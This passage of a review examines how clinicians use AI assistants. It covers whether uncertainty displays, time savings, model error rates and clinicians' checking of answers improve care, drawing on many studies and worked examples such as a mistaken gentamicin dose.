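Experiments give little reason to think that adding an uncertainty score will make people read more carefully. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 American graduates outside medicine eight hard medical questions with AI answers, half of which were wrong. Participants saw no uncertainty information, one score for the whole answer, a diagram scoring each step of the reasoning, or shading on uncertain words.

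None of the displays made participants significantly more accurate. The single score made them slightly less sure of their own answers. With the diagram, they clicked on source links for 32% of questions, compared with 56% when they saw no uncertainty information, and also searched the web less. Shaded words made them agree with the AI more often. Doctors might do better because they can compare an answer with what they already know. But the diagram result suggests that people may treat a display of uncertainty as a replacement for checking, which is worrying.

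Even medical experts sometimes accepted an AI model's errors in a small test reported in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026). Five experts classified images of blood cells with help from a model that displayed uncertainty scores. When the model was wrong, they agreed with it in 12 of 30 responses. Some of its wrong predictions had low uncertainty scores, so the display sometimes gave the experts a reason to trust an error.

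Losing confidence is not necessarily bad, because it may reflect a more realistic view. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) found that showing users the uncertainty in a forecast made them less confident in their decisions, but their confidence was not significantly related to how well they performed.

Doctors sometimes trust an AI system's output more when it comes with uncertainty information. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed outlines that an AI system had drawn on spinal scans. They rated their trust in the outlines 3.8 out of 5 with uncertainty information and 3.2 without it, and they finished a little sooner when they had it. This may be because uncertainty about an outline can direct a doctor to a particular part of the image, while "63% confidence" in an antibiotic doesn't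 indicate what to check. Higher trust is an improvement only if the outlines are accurate enough to justify it.

An expert interviewed for *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (2025) pointed out that clinicians tell each other how confident they are when giving an opinion. They often do this by saying what to watch for. A colleague might say, "I'd use linezolid, but keep an eye on her platelets and talk to the transplant team today." The advice includes one definite recommendation and where it could go wrong. Rahdari and colleagues did not test advice in this form, so it is unclear whether the clinicians in their study would have read beyond the drug's name.

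### How much can 12 clinicians show?

Eleven of the 12 participants were between 28 and 35, nine were men, and half were still in training. Age and experience could affect how clinicians read an answer. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) found that senior clinicians verified a different kind of AI tool much more actively than junior ones, although it had only 16 participants. Experienced consultants might therefore have scanned less, or scanned just as much and then checked the facts elsewhere.

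The percentages are also less exact than they look. Twelve clinicians with two cases each make at most 24 encounters, so one encounter shifts a result by about four percentage points. Nobody's health depended on the answers, so clinicians might read more carefully when treating a real patient, or less carefully when a nurse is waiting and the phone is ringing.

The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o help analyse the transcripts by answering 15 multiple-choice questions about each encounter, such as whether the clinician read or scanned the reply, and quoting its evidence. They ran this five times. The lead researcher had already coded everything by hand, and the team compared the two sets of answers before settling on final answers. On the question about reading, the lead researcher agreed with the majority of the runs 96% of the time, but all five runs agreed only 71% of the time.

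A more basic problem is that transcripts record only speech, so they identify clinicians who said they were skimming but contain little evidence of anyone who read three paragraphs in silence. The researchers could watch people scroll but did not track their eyes. The 70% is therefore a rough estimate, though the clinicians' remarks leave little doubt that many were scanning.

### Exploring a year of data in a 20-minute consultation

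Pakianathan, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring AI-Augmented Sensemaking of Patient-Generated Health Data*, found much more enthusiasm for chat. They visited 16 health professionals who advise people on exercise to reduce the risk of heart disease. Each professional reviewed a year of invented data on patients' physical activity, sitting time, blood pressure and sleep, like the data that watches and home monitors collect. The professionals saw charts with and without AI summaries, then spent about 15 minutes questioning a chat tool about one patient. The tool could describe trends, compare measurements and draw new charts on request.

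One participant said that "in the consultation with the patients we have 20 minutes" and thought the summaries and chat would help provide good care in that time. Another was impressed to get a new graph in under a minute, because the team lacked the skills to produce one. The researchers checked the averages the tool had given in these chats and found that they differed from the true values by 2.7% on average.

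The 20-minute figure refers to the participants' normal working day. The study had no strict time limit and no patients in the room, so it shows only that clinicians expected the chat to fit into a short consultation. The participants were also young, aged 23 to 42. Their enthusiasm comes mainly from interviews after a brief trial, whereas Rahdari and colleagues recorded what clinicians did with an answer.

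The cardiac task was also better suited to chat. The cardiac professionals were asking what had happened to a patient, and the data contained the answer. The researchers had stopped the tool from recommending treatment or exercise. The clinicians choosing an antibiotic had to weigh risks they could not settle from a chart, for a patient who might die. They also had their own plans and were used to looking up drugs in other ways, so a long answer added little. If the cardiac professionals didn't ask the tool, they often had to do without the analysis.

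The form of the answer mattered too. Rahdari's clinicians wanted to inspect information quickly, which a chart allows but paragraphs rarely did. The cardiac professionals could compare the AI summaries with charts on the same screen, and one described reading the summary first and then checking it against the graphs. Another noticed that a summary had assigned a patient a stage of high blood pressure that the readings did not support. A third would consider using the chat instead of reviewing the raw data, but would then not see the readings that could reveal such a mistake.

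## Does a chat assistant save time once its answers are checked?

Doctors were short of time to look things up long before chat-format assistants existed. Ely, Osheroff and colleagues visited 103 family doctors in eastern Iowa for two half-days each and collected the 1,101 questions the doctors asked (*Analysis of questions asked by family physicians regarding patient care*, 2000). The doctors did not immediately pursue 64% of the questions. When they did look for an answer, they found one 80% of the time and spent less than two minutes on average, using readily available printed references and people. Only two questions led to a formal literature search. One of the three most common types was "What is the dose of drug X?", so the gentamicin question is typical.

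A later review, *Clinical questions raised by clinicians at the point of care* (2014), found much the same. It pooled 11 studies in which researchers interviewed clinicians after each patient visit, covering 7,012 questions. Clinicians had an average of 0.57 questions per patient, pursued 51% of them and found answers to 78% of those they pursued. At these rates, a doctor who sees 20 patients in a day has about 11 questions, looks up 6 and gets an answer to 4 or 5. The main reasons for not looking were lack of time and doubt that a useful answer existed.

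*Impact of a Search Engine on Clinical Decisions* reports that studies of primary care physicians found from 0.07 to 1.85 questions per patient. Despite this wide range, doctors clearly drop many questions, including many that they postpone. In *Information‐seeking behaviour of primary care clinicians in Singapore at the point‐of‐care*, eight clinicians left a consultation with an unanswered question that they intended to look up later, and four of them looked it up.

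A chat-format assistant therefore competes with a search of a few minutes at most, and often with no search at all.

### Asking, reading and checking

A doctor who uses a chat assistant spends time asking the question, reading the answer and checking it. For the gentamicin question, much of the checking is the same work as looking the drug up in a reference book, which the doctor was hoping to avoid.

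Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a search in a reference work takes 180 seconds, that asking an assistant and reading its answer take 60, and that a full check takes 150. An unchecked answer saves the doctor 120 seconds. A fully checked answer takes 210 seconds, which is 30 more than the search. If the doctor checks a share *f* of all answers, the average saving per question in seconds is

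180 − (60 + 150*f*) = 120 − 150*f*.

Checking every answer loses 30 seconds per question, and checking half of them saves 45. The doctor breaks even by checking 80%.

In this example, the doctor saves time only on the answers they don't check. If they check five of ten answers, the five unchecked ones save ten minutes and the five checked ones lose two and a half, for a net saving of seven and a half minutes.

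The result depends heavily on how long the reference search would have taken. Hoogendam (2008), in *Answers to Questions Posed During Daily Patient Care*, used a web portal to time searches by 70 hospital doctors in the Netherlands during their daily work. Searches took 241 seconds on average in UpToDate and 291 in PubMed, a database of journal articles. The clock ran until the doctor reported whether the search had worked, so interruptions may have lengthened some of these times. The Iowa doctors, by contrast, averaged under 120 seconds. Here is the same calculation with each search time, keeping 60 seconds for asking and reading and 150 for a check:

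| Reference search | Saving if the doctor checks every answer | Saving if the doctor checks half | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 seconds (upper limit from Ely and colleagues) | −90 seconds | −15 seconds | 40% |
| 180 seconds (illustration) | −30 seconds | 45 seconds | 80% |
| 241 seconds (UpToDate, from Hoogendam) | 31 seconds | 106 seconds | None: full checking still saves time |

An assistant is therefore most likely to save time on questions that are slow to look up. For a quick question, such as the usual dose of a common drug, a doctor who intends to check the answer might as well go straight to the reference work. Even in the bottom row, most of the possible saving depends on skipping checks. A doctor who checks nothing saves 181 seconds, compared with 31 for one who checks everything.

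The example also assumes that every check confirms the answer. If one check in ten reveals a mistake and the doctor then has to do the 180-second search, the average check takes 168 seconds and the break-even share falls from 80% to about 71%. This assumes that the doctor notices the mistakes. But checks could become quicker. With a 180-second search, checking every answer saves time if each check takes less than 120 seconds, which might be possible when a citation opens at the right passage.

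Skipping a check is sometimes reasonable. A doctor who asks an assistant to confirm a dose she has prescribed for years has already compared the answer with her own knowledge, though she also had the least to gain from asking.

### What happened in the GPT-4 trials

The best-known measurements come from two randomized trials of GPT-4, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old. In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six clinical vignettes (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). For each one, the physicians named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against them, chose the most likely and proposed next steps. All of them could use their usual resources, such as UpToDate and Google, and half could also use GPT-4.

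Physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, and their median time per case was 519 seconds with it and 565 without it. Neither difference was statistically significant. After adjusting for differences between physicians and cases, the researchers estimated that GPT-4 saved 82 seconds per case, but the data were compatible with anything from a saving of 195 seconds to a loss of 31 (95% confidence interval). Physicians who already used the chatbot more than once a month seemed to save more time than the others, perhaps because they were quicker at asking questions, but that difference was also too uncertain to rely on.

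GPT-4 alone, with a prompt the researchers had refined, had a median score of 92%. The physicians had access to a tool that outscored them but gained little from it. *Augmentation or erosion* lists possible reasons, including poor prompts and physicians dismissing correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but notes that the trial tested none of them. If physicians did dismiss correct suggestions, they gained nothing from the time they spent asking and reading.

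A second trial by largely the same team, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), covered management, meaning decisions on tests and treatment, such as how to follow up a lung nodule found by chance on a scan. The 92 physicians received each case in stages and could not change earlier answers.

This time GPT-4 improved the physicians' answers but slowed them down. They scored 43.0% with it and 35.7% without it, an adjusted difference of 6.5 percentage points. They spent an average of 801.5 seconds per case with it and 690.2 without it, an adjusted difference of 119 seconds (95% confidence interval 17 to 221), and the GPT-4 group completed roughly 20 fewer cases in the hour. The scores look low because the marking scheme gave points for every reasonable answer the experts could list. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (Goh,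 Gallo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, explains that 40% is neither a pass nor a fail.

The extra time that physicians spent using GPT-4 would explain only a small part of their higher scores. Each additional minute on a case was associated with only 0.6 more points, so two minutes would account for little more than one point of the difference. When the researchers adjusted for time, GPT-4 users were still 5.4 points ahead. Adjusting for the length of the answers cut their lead to 3.7 points. Wrong answers lost no marks, so some of the remaining lead could come from listing more ideas. The researchers suggest that using the chatbot may also have given physicians a "time out" to think harder about the patient.

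Two extra minutes could be worthwhile if they lead to a better plan, especially in a complicated case. But that improves quality without saving time, so it doesn't help a doctor who doesn't have the two minutes.

It is unclear why GPT-4 slowed physicians down in one trial and not in the other. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* suggests the reason may be differences in the tasks, the information available, the scoring or the way physicians interacted with the model. The staged cases may also have required more typing, since physicians had to tell GPT-4 about each new development to get up-to-date advice.

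Neither trial measured how long physicians spent checking GPT-4's answers, and neither required them to check. It is therefore unclear how much of the extra 119 seconds they spent asking, reading, checking or thinking. If they checked only some of the answers, checking all of them would have taken even longer.

### Real consultations in Kenya

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer and much larger trial, run in 16 Kenyan clinics in 2025. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, practitioners who hold a three-year diploma, to work with or without a language model in the electronic health record. The officers saw 9,691 participating patients. The software produced recommendations automatically while the officers wrote their notes, so it was not a chat-format assistant.

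The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups. The middle half of consultations took between 8 and 17 minutes with the model and between 7 and 17 without it. If the model made any difference to the length, it made some consultations slightly longer. Officers who had the model wrote better notes while spending little or no extra time.

The Kenyan result is more relevant to daily practice than the vignette trials because it comes from real patients in working clinics. It is still weak evidence about the time checking takes, because the officers could ignore the recommendations, and reading advice without acting on it takes very little time. The researchers also did not decide to compare consultation times until after the trial.

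Hsu, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to a chat-format assistant in *Improving Clinical Decision-Making in Treating Airway Diseases With an Expert System*. They loaded guidelines on asthma and chronic lung disease into NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers questions about documents, and introduced it to 20 staff in a Taiwanese emergency department. Questionnaire answers showed no significant saving in consultation time overall, although physicians answered more favourably than other staff. The questionnaire recorded opinions, and people often misjudge how long they spend on a task.

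### When doctors read every word

Drafting tools are better for studying full checking, because a doctor is expected to read a letter or report before sending it. Many health systems now use language models to draft replies to patients' messages. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* covers 10,679 replies by 122 physicians over three periods. Among the 25 physicians who got the drafts first, the median time spent reading rose from 26 seconds in the first period to 31 in the second and third. The median time spent replying went from 70 seconds to 60 and then 65. Adding the medians gives only a rough total, which was 96 seconds in the first period, 91 in the second and 96 in the third.

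Some of these changes may be unrelated to AI, since the times also shifted slightly among the 70 physicians who had no drafts. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* says the study found a significant increase in reading time, no change in reply time and significantly longer replies.

*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patient messages published between 2023 and 2025. In real-world pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they used. Measured time savings were inconsistent, yet many clinicians felt less burdened. Correcting a draft may be less tiring than writing a reply from scratch, even when it takes as long, so clinicians' impressions are poor evidence that a tool saves time.

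Doctors may also feel obliged to check everything in a draft, even when it is good. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), three physicians reviewed 24 AI-drafted reports on how well patients with chronic diseases were following their treatment. The software put each section of text beside a chart of the relevant data to make checking quicker. The physicians then rated the reports from 1 to 10, with 5 meaning as good as the reports they wrote themselves.

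The average rating was 4.86, close to the physicians' own standard. The physicians changed only about 8% of the content and found one minor safety concern and no serious ones. But they rated the time and effort saved at 4.79, not significantly different from writing the reports themselves. Zhang and colleagues call this an "accountability paradox": physicians are legally and professionally responsible for the report, so they have to verify all of it however accurate the AI is.

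The explanation is plausible, but the study gives it limited support. Zhang and colleagues did not report timing the reviews, so their statement that review time was "comparable" to manual writing rests on the physicians' ratings. The three physicians also disagreed about how much time they saved, with one rating it 5.38 and another 4.00. The physician who gave the lowest rating for time also thought least of the drafts, and may have found checking slow because the drafts needed more work. Fourteen of the 24 cases were urgent, and a doctor might reasonably check those in full even without a fear of blame.

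The study is still a useful warning about the limits of better models. A more accurate model reduces the time doctors spend correcting mistakes, but not the time they spend looking for them, unless they decide to look less carefully.

### Can the time be saved elsewhere?

Chat assistants may still save time in other parts of the working day, particularly on paperwork. The best support comes from tasks that take a long time to do by hand. In *Large language models versus expert clinicians in optimizing Chinese patient education materials*, clinicians took an average of 18.5 minutes to rewrite a patient leaflet on jaw joint disorders themselves and 5.1 minutes to review an AI draft, a saving of 72%. The reviewed leaflets were as accurate as those that clinicians wrote alone. Leaflets are an unusually favourable case, though, because they contain general information that a specialist knows well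 and there is no patient record to check them against.

The saving is much less certain for documents about individual patients. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026) asked 17 eye doctors at Kyoto University Hospital to write a discharge summary and a referral letter for each of six invented patients. Eight edited AI drafts, and nine started from a template without AI. The AI group was 59 seconds faster on summaries and 53 seconds slower on referrals, and neither difference was statistically significant.

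These results fit the earlier arithmetic. Without AI, a summary took about seven and a half minutes and a referral about three, so a draft could save more time on the summary. The doctors also wrote the summary first, so they already knew the case when they wrote the referral. Takayama and colleagues suggest that referrals vary more in style and that doctors had to rework the rigid template to suit their preferences. With so few doctors, the difference between the two documents could also be due to chance.

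The trial also shows what the checking achieved. Experts rated the documents from 0 to 10 without knowing who or what had written them:

| Document | Doctor alone | AI draft edited by a doctor | Unedited AI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summary | 6.9 | 7.8 | 6.0 |
| Referral letter | 6.8 | 8.0 | 5.3 |

The unedited drafts were by far the quickest to produce and got the lowest ratings. A doctor who skipped the review would have saved several minutes on each summary and sent out a worse document. The team had chosen a small model partly for speed, and a current model would probably write better drafts. Only one expert rated each document, and the hospital department had helped develop the software, so the ratings need confirmation from elsewhere.

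Software can also save a doctor's time by working with the patient beforehand. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomized trial in real consultations, with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists. Some patients first answered a chatbot's questions about their symptoms and history, and the chatbot wrote a report for the specialist. Their consultations lasted 3.14 minutes on average, compared with 4.41 minutes for patients who had not used it. This saved specialists 76 seconds per consultation, but some of the work moved to the patients, who spent their own time answering the questions. The trial also provides little evidence about whether a chatbot saves time when a doctor has to check a treatment recommendation.

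### Questions that nobody would have asked

The other reply is that measuring time misses the main benefit. A doctor who uses an assistant to answer a question they would otherwise have dropped spends more time than if they hadn't asked, but the patient may get better care.

The evidence for this is indirect. A faster tool should lead clinicians to pursue more of the questions they now drop for lack of time. Because a chat assistant replies to almost anything, they could also stop doubting that a useful answer exists, even when the reply doesn't justify that confidence. However, *Clinical questions raised by clinicians at the point of care* found that the share of questions clinicians pursued had stayed fairly stable even as online references, which were also supposed to make answers quick to find, became widely available.

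More questions would also mean more answers to check. Using the same illustrative times, the doctor with 20 patients and 11 questions a day would take 18 minutes to look up 6 questions in a reference work. Putting all 11 to an assistant would take 11 minutes without any checking and more than 38 minutes with full checking. In 18 minutes, the doctor could ask all 11 questions and fully check two of the answers.

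## Can clinicians tell when an answer is wrong?

Researchers have seldom tested how well clinicians catch mistakes when they check an answer, but in the tests they have run, clinicians usually missed most of the errors. One reason is that a full check involves several tasks, and the quickest one leaves many errors undetected.

### Three steps of verification

*Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) divides verification into three steps. The doctor first confirms that the cited source exists and contains the claim, which may take little more than following a link. The doctor then checks that the assistant has interpreted the source correctly, which requires knowing whom the study excluded, how strong its evidence is and whether other studies disagree. Finally, the doctor decides whether the conclusion follows from all the evidence and suits this particular patient. A doctor who has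 completed all three steps has more or less worked out the answer unaided.

Checking the explanation does not always expose a wrong answer. *Integrating AI into clinical education* (2025) describes a test of whether 142 trainees in general practice could spot ChatGPT-4o's errors. The researchers sorted the errors into correct answers with flawed explanations, wrong answers with explanations that contradict the facts, and wrong answers with correct explanations. Comparing the explanation with a textbook gives a trainee a good chance of catching a wrong answer if the explanation contradicts the facts. If the explanation is correct, the same check makes the wrong answer look more trustworthy. Checking the explanation can also lead a trainee to reject a correct answer because its explanation is flawed.

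### A wrong dose with sound citations

Suppose that the 70 kg man who needs gentamicin is 65, and that his kidneys were healthy until last night. His creatinine was 0.7 mg per decilitre at eight in the evening and 1.7 at eight this morning. The doctor types in both results and asks for a dose. In this invented example, the assistant recommends 490 mg every 36 hours and cites two sources. One is the paper that introduced the Cockcroft-Gault formula, a standard way to estimate a man's creatinine clearance from his age, weight and creatinine:

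clearance = (140 − age) × weight / (72 × creatinine) = (75 × 70) / (72 × 1.7) ≈ 43 ml a minute.

The other is a dosing table that recommends 7 mg per kg every 36 hours for a clearance between 40 and 59.

Both sources exist and contain what the assistant attributes to them, and the arithmetic is correct. But the formula is accurate only when creatinine is steady. Creatinine takes time to build up after the kidneys stop removing it, so the formula overestimates kidney function while the level is still climbing.

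A rough calculation gives the size of the error. While the man's creatinine was steady at last night's level, his kidneys removed it as fast as his muscles made it, about 525 mg every 12 hours. Overnight the level rose by 10 mg per litre in roughly 42 litres of body water, so 420 mg stayed in his body and his kidneys removed only 105 mg. At an average level of 12 mg per litre, they cleared 8.75 litres in 12 hours, or about 12 ml a minute instead of 43.

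With a clearance of 43, less than 1% of the first dose would remain when the second was due, compared with nearly a quarter with a clearance of 12. Both figures assume that gentamicin spreads through about 17.5 litres of fluid and leaves only through the kidneys. Prolonged high levels can damage the kidneys further and harm hearing.

A doctor who opened both citations would find nothing wrong with the quoted passages. To catch the mistake, the doctor would have to look at the evening result and know why it matters.

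Similar errors occur in real clinics. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examined advice from GPT-4o in 16 Kenyan clinics between July and September 2024. Clinicians pressed a button in the health record and received several paragraphs about the patient. In one case the model flagged an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal. The warning might be reasonable at sea level, but Nairobi is about 1,800 metres up, and healthy people there have lower readings because the air is thinner.

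Physicians who reviewed 1,469 of these responses judged that 99% fully or mostly followed local guidelines, but they found potentially harmful recommendations in 115. At least 101 of those 115 were rated as fully or mostly following the guidelines, since only 14 of all the responses reviewed were not. A clinician who checked only whether the advice broadly matched the guidelines would probably have missed the harmful recommendations in them.

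### How often are the answers wrong?

Medical AI has no single error rate, partly because researchers define errors differently. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) counts any misleading medical content as a medical hallucination. *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination* (Liang, Sheffield and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for statements that the source document doesn't support, even if they are true.

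CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* describes a test of five chatbots in fields prone to misinformation. The researchers acknowledged that their adversarial questions may have made poor answers look more common than they are in ordinary use.

The table compares results from Liang and colleagues and from the Kenyan clinics with results for three other tasks. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) studied AI-written consultation notes. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* tested GPT-5 on orthopaedic exam questions, and *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* examined AI checks of prescriptions.

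| Study | Model and date | Task | What counted as an error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agweyu and colleagues | GPT-4o, used in 2024 | Advice during clinic visits | Fabricated or clinically inaccurate content | 3.4% of responses |
| Agweyu and colleagues | GPT-4o, used in 2024 | Advice during clinic visits | Potentially harmful recommendation | 7.8% of responses |
| Asgari and colleagues | 18 experimental set-ups, published May 2025 | Consultation notes | Content with no basis in the original data | 1.47% of sentences |
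| *Accuracy Is Not Enough* | GPT-5, published January 2026 | 203 exam questions | Wrong answer | 21.7% of answers |
| *Locally Deployed Large Language Models* | Locally run model, published September 2026 | 213 prescriptions | Hallucination in the review | 19.7% of prescriptions |
| Liang and colleagues | GPT-5, published September 2026 | Judging clinical trials for bias | No support found in the trial report | 35.7% of judgements |

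Even when error rates are low, doctors can encounter errors regularly. At the rates in Asgari's study, a doctor who reads ten notes of 20 sentences each will come across about three hallucinations. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that 44% of the hallucinations in that study could have affected a patient's diagnosis or management, so one or two of the three would be serious. In the Kenyan clinics, harmful recommendations were more than twice as common as hallucinations, and the most common type was an inappropriate medication.

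The highest rate in the table comes from a study of answers about research trials, not advice about patients, so it does not mean that a third of AI medical advice is false. Liang and colleagues gave GPT-5 and two older OpenAI models the reports of 97 randomized trials, all from a review of programmes to prevent mental disorders and promote well-being. The models filled in a standard questionnaire about whether weaknesses in each trial could have biased its results. For each answer, a search program picked five passages from the trial report by matching words, and GPT-5 then judged whether those passages supported the answer and its explanation. It rated 60% to 65% of the answers as "supported" in this sense, depending on which model had written them.

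Many of the unsupported answers were probably correct. When Liang and colleagues reduced the overall verdicts on bias to two categories, all of GPT-5's verdicts matched those of human reviewers, yet only about 63% counted as supported. A keyword search can miss a passage that makes the same point in different words. Support also rose when the AI judge was given five passages instead of one, so some of the missing evidence was probably elsewhere in the report. The study used a single AI judge, which was also one of the models under test and may make systematic mistakes.

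The finding still matters for verification, because a doctor who trusts a correct but unsupported answer has either been lucky or relied on the model's past accuracy, and neither helps if a colleague asks for the evidence.

### Where newer models do better

Newer models make fewer factual errors. ICT&Health's *How well does OpenAI’s GPT-5 answer health questions?* reports a hallucination rate on medical questions of 15.8% for GPT-4o and 1.6% for GPT-5 with longer reasoning switched on. Without longer reasoning, GPT-5's rate was still a quarter of GPT-4o's.

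Exam results have improved too. *Performance and Hallucination Analysis of Large Language Models on European Anesthesiology Examinations* found large gains since 2023, when GPT-3.5 scored 70.5% on one of the exams. But no current model clearly hallucinated less than the others. Five models scored nearly perfectly in *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*.

Giving a model good reference material can help as much as replacing the model. In the prescription study, hallucinations fell from 19.7% of prescriptions to 4.7% after the researchers supplied the model with reference knowledge. Before that, nearly half the hallucinations were wrong dosing advice. Eight of the ten remaining hallucinations concerned drug interactions, mostly in patients taking more than two drugs at once. Doctors are also most likely to want help with these patients.

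Newer models do not improve at everything, however. *New model old risks* reports a test in which researchers inserted one invented medical detail into otherwise standard cases. GPT-5 accepted or elaborated on the invention in 65% of runs, compared with 53% for GPT-4o. A cautionary instruction cut GPT-5's rate to 7.67%. Doctors rarely invent details, but they do mistype results and copy old diagnoses that turn out to be wrong. An assistant that builds on such a mistake gives the doctor another reason to believe it.

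Models also struggle when they have little information. In *Evaluating AI chatbots in clinical decision-making*, Raths (2026) interviewed Marc Succi, whose team tested 21 models on clinical scenarios. The models were good at reaching a final diagnosis when they had full information, but early in a case they failed to give the complete list of plausible diagnoses more than 80% of the time. That is a strict standard, since leaving out one diagnosis counts as failure. Succi attributes the weakness to an inherent limit of language models, but that is hard to establish by testing existing ones.

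### How many errors do clinicians catch?

In a September 2026 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, junior clinicians working through simulated encounters caught only 15.8% of the hallucinations in medical information from GPT-4o, according to Ashoo. About 13% of the clinicians caught none. (GPT-4o's reported hallucination rate is also 15.8%, by coincidence.)

The clinicians were no better at spotting hallucinations when the stakes were higher. This undermines a common defence of partial checking, that doctors can skim routine answers and concentrate on those that could hurt someone. The juniors may have tried to do this and failed, or not tried because no real patient was at risk.

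There are good reasons to doubt that the 15.8% applies to an experienced doctor treating real patients with a current assistant, but practising doctors also miss many errors. PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarizes a 2025 simulation in which Biro and colleagues showed 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. Epocrates reports that physicians submitted 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited and that, for each error, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to address it adequately. Several must have edited a faulty draft without properly fixing the error. Three-quarters of the participants considered the drafts safe.

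On those figures, the practising physicians let through about seven errors in ten. They may have done better than the juniors because of their experience, or because errors in a short message are easier to see. Other research suggests that experience helps. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment in which wrong AI suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists, though less often than inexperienced ones. Training may offer less protection. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI still reasoned less well about diagnoses when ChatGPT's suggestions contained planted errors.

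Even people assigned to find errors may disagree about what is wrong. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, three evaluators with different levels of expertise assessed 70 chatbot answers to questions about drug treatment. The beginner found factual errors in 46% of the answers, the advanced evaluator in 33% and the expert in 56%. The researchers considered their agreement too weak to be reliable. The expert also found errors in 17% of the answers written by physicians.

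In the Kenyan study of real consultations, reviewers judged that clinicians had fully adopted 25 of the 115 potentially harmful recommendations and partly adopted 42, or 58% in all. Clinicians did not act on the other 48, but they may have ignored some of these without recognizing them as harmful. They also ignored much of the good advice, making no changes in response to the model in 62% of all the consultations reviewed. Follow-up found no patients who had been harmed by the model's advice.

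A better model reduces the number of errors that reach patients even if clinicians get no better at spotting them. At the rates ICT&Health reports, GPT-4o would hallucinate in 158 of 1,000 answers, and clinicians who catch 15.8% of those answers would miss 133. GPT-5 with longer reasoning would hallucinate in 16, and clinicians would miss about 13.

Clinicians may catch an even smaller share of a model's errors as the model improves. The obvious mistakes are likely to disappear first, leaving the subtle ones. Errors also become so rare that readers stop watching for them. If 1.6% of answers contain a hallucination, a doctor who asks ten questions a day will encounter one about every six days. A doctor who misses the first few may conclude that the model doesn't hallucinate.

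### How much do clinicians check in daily work?

*Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026) surveyed staff at a large Romanian hospital between January and March 2026. The 56 respondents who used AI for clinical documents at least weekly, mostly ChatGPT, estimated that they checked 70% of its outputs line by line, on average. They used it mainly for referral letters, discharge letters and discharge summaries, which other clinicians rely on when they take over a patient's care.

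Of these users, 36 had found at least one error that could have affected a patient's diagnosis, treatment, follow-up or safety. They reported checking 74% of outputs, while the other 20, who had never found such an error, reported checking 64%. Finding an error may make people more careful. Or people who check less may find fewer errors, in which case some of the 20 had seen serious errors without noticing them.

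Users who trusted the tools more checked less, although the link was modest. The survey cannot show whether checking less was sensible. A clinician who doesn't check a translation of a standard leaflet but checks every drug list may be using limited time well. The figures are also the users' own estimates.

Human review works well under good conditions. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts notes from speech, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. These errors may be easier to catch than those in a chat answer, because a misheard word often makes no sense in its sentence and a doctor who was present can remember what the patient said. A doctor who asks a chat-format assistant an unfamiliar question has neither advantage.

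### Why fluent prose hides errors

A person's ability to write well about a medical problem is some evidence that they understand it. A junior colleague who doesn't know how gentamicin behaves in failing kidneys will struggle to write four precise paragraphs about it. Their note will probably be short or vague, or include "I think" and "check with pharmacy". In conversation they may hesitate or look something up. Doctors also know from experience which colleagues are reliable on which subjects.

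A language model can write precise medical prose even when it has the dose wrong. It learned the style of medical writing from the same text as the facts, and it can reproduce that style on topics where it learned few facts. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes the output of such models as often indistinguishable from what experts write. Doctors therefore can't use the style of an answer to judge whether its writer knows the subject, which is normally easy to do.

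Some invented numbers show what the signal is worth. Suppose that a colleague is wrong 10% of the time, and hesitates over 60% of wrong answers but only 10% of right ones. If the colleague hesitates, the chance that the answer is wrong is

(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 40%.

If the colleague sounds sure, the chance of a wrong answer falls to about 5%. The doctor can check the hesitant answers and accept most of the others. Now suppose an assistant is also wrong 10% of the time but sounds equally sure whether it is right or wrong. Every answer then has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the doctor can't use tone to choose which ones to check. This makes the assistant much harder to use safely, even though it is as accurate as the colleague.

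Adding "I may be mistaken" to every answer would not help clinicians spot the wrong ones, because the warning would appear on right and wrong answers alike.

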